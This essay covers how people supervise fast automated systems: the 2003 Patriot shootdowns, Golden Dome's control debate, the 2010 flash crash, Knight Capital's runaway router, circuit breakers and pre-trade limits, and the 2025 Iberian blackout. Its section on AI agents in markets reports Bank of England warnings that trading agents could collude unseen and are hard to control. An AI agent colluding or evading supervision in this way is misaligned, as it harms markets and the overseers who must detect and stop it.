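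Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission over south-central Iraq. Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. Hawley says that there was no object behind this track, and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. An interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found one of the F/A-18s instead. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different explanation from Central Command, in which operators at two batteries and the command post all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and each report made the other operators more confident.

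The disagreement may never be settled. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had spent part of the war with the battalion, found that none of its electronic data recorders had been working. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) relies largely on unnamed Army sources for its account of that night. They told him that the track looked highly credible, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo Battery, one of the battalion's units. The command post's display showed the same thing.

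The battalion's tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The director had either forgotten that the batteries were in that mode or never known it. Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the published summary did not explain how.

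Riggs describes only seconds remaining before the predicted impact, but no investigator published the number. An operator could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he had seen two launches, and he tried to evade the interceptors. His father told reporters that they destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds.

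An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. To do so, the director would have had to notice a launch they had not intended, realise that the track was wrong and get the abort order carried out in roughly ten seconds. Hawley thought that the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board had judged with hindsight. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

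The realistic chance to veto came before the order, while the launchers were still on standby, and to use it someone had to check the target's speed first. Another crew made a similar check that night. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, saw the second F/A-18 reclassified as a ballistic missile on its screen. It had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They had more time because they were further from the front.

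The next day, after Echo Battery had lost contact with the command post, its screen showed fifteen missiles at once. Its officers had authority to shoot but held fire because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. The equipment had not improved since the day before, so the crew's distrust probably prevented another shootdown. That distrust would have been dangerous if one of the fifteen had been a real missile.

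### Undue trust or faulty identification

Hawley thinks the Army had been heading for such an accident for more than a decade. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use its automatic mode, because the computer handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system and then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley warned against this course in a working paper that was an early version of the 2005 Army report on automation and air defence. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that in the paper he had predicted everything that happened.

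Hawley became involved in the inquiry because Major General Michael Vane asked how to get soldiers to be vigilant at the right moment when they faced "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers people very poor at monitoring automation and stepping in when it fails, for much the same reasons that researchers who study lost awareness give. He doubts that even good training would make people reliable at it.

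Hawley thought training still mattered because the Army had taught the wrong things. Crews practised set drills until they could join the duty rota, but rarely practised difficult cases in which the computer might be wrong. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Others emphasized equipment and doctrine. The Defense Science Board (2005) named three shortfalls. The first was in IFF, whose encrypted form had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. The second was the poor exchange of information between air defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was the Patriot's operating philosophy. The system ran largely automatically and operators were trained to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks.

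In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the computer had misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile tracks would have been false. At one flight in 1,000, more than four-fifths would have been false. A crew should therefore doubt a missile symbol even if the computer classifies almost every aircraft correctly, but the Army had trained its crews to trust it.

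The case for blaming identification is strong for the Tornado, because the Ministry of Defence concluded that a working encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Identification is a weaker explanation for the F/A-18. If Hawley is right that the track corresponded to no real object, there was nothing there to reply to an IFF signal, so better transponders would not have removed the track from the screen.

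Hawley's critics and allies agree more than their differences in emphasis suggest. The Ministry of Defence counted firing doctrine and training among the causes of the Tornado's loss, and the Defense Science Board asked for more operator control as well as better IFF. But more control would have done little to protect the Tornado's crew unless the Patriot operators also had better information. Hawley's evidence comes partly from his own long experience with one weapon, but his explanation is hard to dismiss as hindsight because he gave his warning in 1992.

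### What the Army changed

The first changes came during the war, after the loss of the F/A-18. Commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's blog post *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units' engagements, also stopped letting them fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thought that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, so the effect of the delay was never tested. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017, when Hawley wrote.

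The Army later added more oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

Hawley was much less satisfied with the rest. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to make mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. He also wanted the Army to test how people and automation work together while engineers could still change the design. The usual process left most of that testing until the system was nearly complete.

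### Why missile defences have automatic modes

Hawley nevertheless supports highly automated missile defence. Engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to direct each one, and a large attack makes this harder. If a crew took a minute to judge each track, the time available to the crew that shot down the Tornado, ten missiles arriving together would take ten minutes to judge, and the last would land long before the crew reached it. A defence can also fail because operators distrust the automation and interfere too often. The US Navy's Aegis warships have automatic modes for similar reasons.

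Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone had authorised it to begin, Safeguard's computer largely ran the battle without human intervention. That was reasonable because few friendly aircraft could be in the way and a single missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot worked lower down, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and the Army did not adequately consider the difference.

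The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had certainly or probably intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Commanders feared chemical warheads, and one missile that got through might have killed many more people than the two mistaken shots did.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper by defence contractors for a NATO-linked centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) prefer to keep the operator in the loop except when there is almost no time to respond. Hypersonic weapons, which are very fast and can manoeuvre, make such cases more common.

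### Human control in Golden Dome

The same argument has returned with Golden Dome, the planned network of sensors, satellites and interceptors meant to protect the United States from missiles. In August 2025 an industry speaker named Wald proposed "moving the human from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" when controlling fire, Defense One (2025) reported. Software would recommend interceptions, and two people could do the work of a dozen. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went further that month, arguing that the timelines required battle management without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

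General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. He also sees a role for AI in speeding up decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but object that Guetlein did not explain who decides that the threat has accelerated, or which engagements the machine must then refuse. An adversary might also learn what makes the system change mode. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director gave an order that would have been harmless in one mode but was fatal in another. People supervising a system whose mode changes during an attack must therefore keep track of the mode as well as the missiles.

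The pressure to automate is greatest for interceptors in orbit, which can hit a rising missile only if they are within range while its engines are burning. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect a large attack to leave no time for a human decision on each shot. But a US law from the 1980s, which Hawley quotes, barred agencies from developing strategic defences that could fire on missiles in this phase without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

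Patriot operated under a requirement for "positive human control", but such wording can allow very little control in practice. Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined the term, and that officials were confident of meeting the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He compares the requirement with the Pentagon's later Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

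Golden Dome's early work has concentrated on the command system. Guetlein set two main priorities in January 2026, building a basic version of that system and integrating interceptors into it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. The first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* reported in August 2026. Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that the contracts awarded so far have paid for hardware but not for the rules that would connect a detection to a shot.

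They want people to write and rehearse those rules in advance, and offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model. It can warn civilians within seconds of a radar detection, without anyone approving each warning, because its staff wrote the rules beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is limited because a false warning sends people to a shelter for no reason, while a false engagement can kill a pilot.

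## The 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital failure

Computers place most of the orders on American stock and futures exchanges, and people supervise programs, firms and whole markets rather than approving each order. Exchanges can also cancel some bad trades afterwards, a remedy that a missile crew lacks. Two failures tested this kind of supervision. On 6 May 2010 share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and a rule at a futures exchange interrupted the fall by stopping trading for five seconds. On 1 August 2012 staff at Knight Capital, a large American brokerage firm, took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program that cost the firm hundreds of millions of dollars.

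### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures trading. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already worried about European government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings.

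The company left the timing to an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes this time.

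Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next. If trading firms then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 60,000, the algorithm sells 5,400, even though there are no new buyers.

On 6 May, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, absorbed the early selling for about nine minutes. Over the next three minutes they sold aggressively, and the algorithm sped up its selling as volume rose. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and finished with only about 200 more than they had at the start. By then, orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the price had fallen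 by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds under a rule it had written, called Stop Logic. The rule deals with stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. In a falling market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's computer halts trading when it calculates that such a chain would carry the price outside a set range, but traders can still enter and cancel orders during the halt. Selling pressure eased during the five seconds, more buyers appeared, and the E-Mini then began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

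The fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and went on selling until 2:51. It sold more than half of its order in those last six minutes, when buyers had returned and prices were rising, so the order alone cannot explain the crash.

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), played down the order for a different reason. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the E-Minis traded that day, and less than 9 per cent of those traded while the algorithm was running. But those totals include contracts that fast firms passed back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors selling to change their holdings, rather than to buy back moments later, sold about 80,000 contracts net. The fund's share was more than 40 per cent.

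In 2015 US prosecutors charged another seller, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with trying to move the price by placing large orders that he never intended to fill. He pleaded guilty in 2016. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded that the fund's sale and the state of the market would have been enough to cause the crash without him.

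The worst prices in individual shares came after the futures pause. At about 2:45 p.m. many firms' trading systems paused automatically because prices had passed limits the firms had set, giving staff time to check data and risks. Many firms then offered to trade less or withdrew from the market. Some sell orders met only placeholder bids as low as a penny. The Dow Jones average fell by nearly 1,000 points, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). By about 3 p.m. most shares had returned to near their earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

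### What the pause did that a trader could not

A trader who recognised the crash within seconds could have stopped selling, or even bought, but could not have made anyone else stop. The firms that withdrew from the share market protected themselves but left fewer buyers for everyone else. The futures exchange's rule stopped every participant at once, so no firm lost a trade to a rival by waiting. It also interrupted the trading among fast firms that had been inflating the volume.

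The exchange's computer could apply the rule without understanding the crash, because it only had to compare a projected price with a permitted range. A person would have had to decide whether the fall was a malfunction or a reasonable response to bad news from Europe, and at 2:45 that afternoon both explanations were plausible.

Many people were also looking at old prices. ForexLive (2010) reported that for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the public quotes for 1,665 securities on the New York Stock Exchange were 5 to 20 seconds or more late. The exchange's private feeds carried the same quotes with an average delay of 0.008 seconds. Someone watching the public quotes could have seen prices from before the futures pause after the pause had ended.

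Most people need more than five seconds to decide whether to buy in a collapsing market, so the buyers who came back during the pause were probably mostly programs, along with a few people who were already watching and knew what they wanted to do. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event.

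A pause can also do harm if it covers only part of a market. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a share whose price moved sharply, but rival exchanges did not slow down with it, so an order it delayed could go to another exchange with fewer buyers. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, suggested that this mismatch might have made the fall worse. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported that the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, blamed differing rules across the exchanges.

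### Price bands and halts since 2010

American regulators responded by requiring every exchange to apply circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when prices move past a set limit. Since 2013, the Limit Up-Limit Down rule has barred trades in individual shares outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band extends 5 per cent either way during most of the day. If the average is $100, a careless order to sell, which in 2010 might have traded at a penny, cannot trade below $95. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

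Another rule stops all American share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Near the end of the day, the two smaller falls do not stop trading. The version in force in 2010 used the Dow and started at 10 per cent, so the fall of about 9 per cent on 6 May did not trigger it.

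A fifteen-minute halt gives people time to read the news, telephone colleagues and decide what to do, but whether it also calms them is disputed. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam (1994) gave the main theoretical objection in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Traders who fear being trapped by a halt may sell sooner as prices approach the limit, and so push prices towards it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

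China seemed to provide an example in January 2016. Its new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7 per cent. Prices reached both limits on 4 January, the first day the rule applied. On 7 January they reached the first limit about 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second within a few minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Because the limits were only two percentage points apart, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly, before the second.

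American evidence is more favourable. The market-wide rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, although the exchanges operate the rule they were judging. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath's *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019) found that pauses in single shares on Nasdaq tended to break a price trend and helped traders settle on a price, but that prices were more volatile afterwards.

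Pausing trading in one security can also disrupt the pricing of related ones. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading almost 1,300 times in fewer than 500 securities. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other, but this becomes risky when either may stop trading. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings.

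The case for pausing trading is strongest when a chain of automatic orders is driving the price, as in the E-Mini, and weakest when people are selling because of new information. A fixed price limit applies equally to both.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the firm's failure to an automated router called SMARS. The router divided customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders to send to exchanges.

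On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for it. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the code and did not test Power Peg again. In the last days of July 2012 a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

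When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, an average of about 1,500 a second. It bought and sold 397 million shares in 154 companies. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions and needed a rescue by outside investors within days.

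Knight's staff could have caught the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, naming the router and giving the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

Once trading began, senior employees could see a large volume of positions building up in an account that Knight used for several temporary purposes. The technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so new orders activated it there too.

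### Why 45 minutes was not enough

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. If the loss had built up evenly, a stop after one minute would have limited it to about $10 million and saved about $450 million, and a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved about $409 million.

The assumption that losses accumulated evenly is crude. The botched repair spread the fault to more servers, and a small unwanted holding is easier to sell without moving the price than one worth billions. Both suggest that the early minutes cost less than average, so an early stop would have saved even more. However, the first minutes after the opening are usually among the busiest of the day, which may have increased early losses. Even if these figures are considerably wrong, most of the loss would still have been avoidable.

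Each of Knight's trades happened too fast for anyone to veto, but people had 45 minutes in which they could have stopped the rest of the run, compared with the few seconds that drivers have in takeover experiments. Knight took even longer than 45 minutes to respond, and spent most of that time trying to understand the problem.

Knight Capital's main risk-monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades were made. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff could recognise a breach only if they already knew the limits. In heavy trading it also lagged and produced inaccurate reports. The account mixed positions from different sources, so staff could not quickly find out which system was producing them.

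Staff also tried to repair the router before stopping it. They had to find out why it was trading wrongly before they could repair it, but they could have stopped it knowing only that something was badly wrong, and the positions on their screens were evidence of that from the start. However, the router handled about 1 per cent or more of all trading in listed shares, and disconnecting it would have held up legitimate customers' orders. Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that employees had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

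A kill switch stops a whole system at once. It saves time only if someone has already decided who may use it and on what evidence. It would have helped Knight very little if staff had needed to diagnose the problem before using it. A kill switch also can't reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would have stopped adding to its unwanted holdings but would still have had to dispose of those it had.

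European rules that took effect in 2018 address several of these weaknesses. Firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately, and their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. A separate rule requires a system to shut itself off after a set number of repeated executions and to stay off until a designated employee restarts it. Under that rule, Knight's router would have been off while staff worked out what was wrong, instead of running until they stopped it.

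### Limits checked before an order leaves the firm

The American rule that Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, requires checks at an even earlier stage. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange, who could previously let customers send orders straight to the market unchecked. These brokers must now have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. People set and review the limits, but no person looks at an order before the computer accepts or rejects it.

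Knight's unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million per second. At that average pace, an enforced limit would have stopped the router in about a second. The account also held ordinary positions, so the firm might have needed a higher limit to avoid stopping normal business. Even a $100 million limit would have taken effect in about 40 seconds, before most people could have worked out what they were seeing.

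The rule was already in force in August 2012, and Knight believed that it complied. The firm had several checks on orders before they reached SMARS, its router, but the error arose inside SMARS. Knight also capped how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, and all 212 were of that kind. When Knight assessed its compliance, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because another of its trading groups already had one for some strategies, triggered by the group's profit and loss.

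An earlier accident had not led Knight to review its systems more widely either. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk used leftover test data to generate prices when the market opened, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC criticised it for never checking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In 2013 Knight agreed, without admitting or denying the findings, to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

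Limits also fail when people can override them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million and mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it outright. For the rest, a pop-up warning served as an approval step, which the trader treated as a formality and overrode. The warning contained 711 messages, and only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The rest of the order went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and several European share indices dropped briefly. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

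### Price spikes too short to react to

Knight's failure lasted long enough for people to step in, but many price disturbances are too brief for that. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for very brief crashes and spikes. To count as a crash, a price had to fall at least ten times in a row without rising, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the reverse. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day.

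These events became much more common at durations under about a second. Johnson and colleagues compared that duration with the roughly 0.65 seconds a chess grandmaster needs to recognise that the king is in check. They interpreted the change as a transition from people and machines trading together to machines trading only with each other. In their model, crowds of similar algorithms compete for the same opportunities, and sometimes too many act at once.

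Johnson and colleagues' evidence about timing is stronger than their explanation. They could not observe the crowds of algorithms directly, because the price records did not identify who was trading. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon (2012) offered a simpler explanation, tracing many of these events to a type of order that trades immediately on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. A large order of this kind can use up the available buyers at one price after another within milliseconds, even if the person who placed it took minutes to decide.

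Under either explanation, anyone supervising these events is out of the loop, even with a kill switch within reach. Price bands and limits on order size can still work, because a computer applies them to each order as it arrives. But a 5 per cent band does not prevent a 1 per cent fall, so today's rules would not have stopped many of the events that Johnson and colleagues counted.

### AI agents in the market

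In 2026 the Bank of England, which oversees the stability of Britain's financial system, has been asking whether such controls would be enough if AI agents chose the trades. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a European Central Bank conference in June that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) wanted more advanced rules on governance and accountability. She also raised the possibility of safeguards such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

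Breeden listed these safeguards among the ideas the Bank could explore in simulations, but did not announce a new rule. Her speech may still have been a change of direction, because the Bank had maintained for years that existing rules were sufficient, according to Seers in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*.

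Breeden's main concern about trading is that many agents will respond to the same event in the same way. In 2010 each firm that withdrew from the market acted sensibly, but together they left it without buyers. Agents built on similar models could cause this more often. The Bank is studying such herding with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. The three institutions have AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market to find out which design features make them herd. In April the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

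Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a speech on 11 November that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Hall (2024) had already considered how firms' use of AI models might endanger financial stability in *Monsters in the deep?*. Collusion would be particularly hard for a supervisor to notice, because agents could learn to avoid undercutting each other without exchanging messages, and each trade would look ordinary.

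Many practitioners doubt that such agents will arrive soon. Market participants consulted for the International Monetary Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* expected people to stay in the loop, especially for large investment decisions. Breeden herself said, citing an industry review, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Hall told Members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

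A survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026, gives the doubters some support. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that about 46 per cent of respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so the figures for trading alone may differ. However, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

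Another reason for doubt is that today's large language models are far too slow to compete in trading races that last millionths of a second. An agent would more likely decide what to buy or sell over minutes or hours and leave the individual orders to conventional software. Its supervisor would have more time to veto a decision than anyone facing the spikes that Johnson and colleagues counted. But the mutual fund's algorithm ran for about 20 minutes in 2010, and Knight's router ran for 45, so more time would not be enough without a limit agreed beforehand.

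Existing circuit breakers would stop an AI-driven crash in share prices as readily as any other, because they respond to prices regardless of who is trading. Switching off one faulty model at every firm that uses it would be harder, because an exchange may not know which model chose an order. The Bank's committee wants firms to be able to establish which system began a transaction and on whose authority. The committee is also concerned that agents could move customers' deposits between banks faster than banks and regulators can respond. Limits on share prices would not slow those transfers.

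## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Grid operators cannot pause the system while they work out what is going wrong, as an exchange can by halting trading for fifteen minutes, because power stations must produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. Spain's operators had equipment that could have lowered the dangerously high voltage, but they switched it by hand, and much of it was disconnected when the collapse began.

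### Control at three speeds

Engineers divide the control of a grid by speed. Protection relays clear faults in a fraction of a second, without anyone's approval. Automatic frequency control takes seconds. When a power station fails, the grid's frequency, normally 50 cycles a second in Europe, starts to fall, and other generators automatically raise their output. In continental Europe the reserves for this must reach full power within 30 seconds. Control room operators work over minutes and hours, starting power stations, changing how much power the country exports, and connecting or disconnecting lines.

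Generators can adjust voltage automatically, but Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* lists several methods that operators carry out by hand: switching lines, reactors and capacitors, and adjusting transformers. Some countries have automated part of this work. Spain had automated little of it, so its operators were in the loop for a task that could become urgent within seconds.

### Reactive power and overvoltage

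On an alternating-current grid, some energy moves back and forth between generators, lines and customers' equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power, and it strongly affects voltage. A surplus in one area raises the voltage there, and a shortage lowers it. Long high-voltage lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded and absorb it when heavily loaded, so voltage tends to rise when less power is flowing. If it rises too far, it can damage equipment, and power plants disconnect to protect their own.

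Something must absorb the surplus to bring the voltage down. A shunt reactor is a large coil that does this for as long as it is connected. A conventional power station can vary how much it absorbs as the voltage changes, which engineers call dynamic voltage control.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the useful power they generated, whatever the voltage. At the strongest setting in use, a solar farm producing 100 megawatts absorbed about 20 megavars, the unit of reactive power. If its output halved, so did its absorption, which raised the voltage even if it was already too high. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that almost all other grids with many renewable plants gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago.

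### The half hour before the collapse

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's 472-page final report, published in March 2026. At 12:03 the voltage and power flows across the peninsula began to swing about six times every ten seconds, and they continued to do so for nearly five minutes. The panel traced the swings to the electronic converters that connect renewable plants to the grid in one area of southern Spain. A slower swing followed from 12:19 to 12:22, of a familiar type in which distant parts of the European grid move against each other.

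Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure. They cut Spain's exports, reconnected lines and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a constant amount of power. These measures stopped the swings but raised the voltage, because less power was flowing through more lines.

*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the grid company Red Eléctrica's own account, describes two further effects of its operators' actions. To reduce exports, Red Eléctrica accepted the cheapest offers to cut generation, mostly from solar plants in the south, which absorbed less reactive power as their output fell. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors to support the voltage after the swings pulled it down. When the voltage began to rise at 12:22, they started reconnecting the reactors. They also chose a gas-fired power station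 in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

### From 12:32 to 12:33

By 12:32 the swings had died down and the voltage on the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network was below 420 kV. Then several large renewable plants reduced their output, and the voltage climbed again. The times below come from Power Magazine and from ENTSO-E's slides for the expert panel's press briefing, titled *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

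| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points; large renewable plants cut about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
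| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

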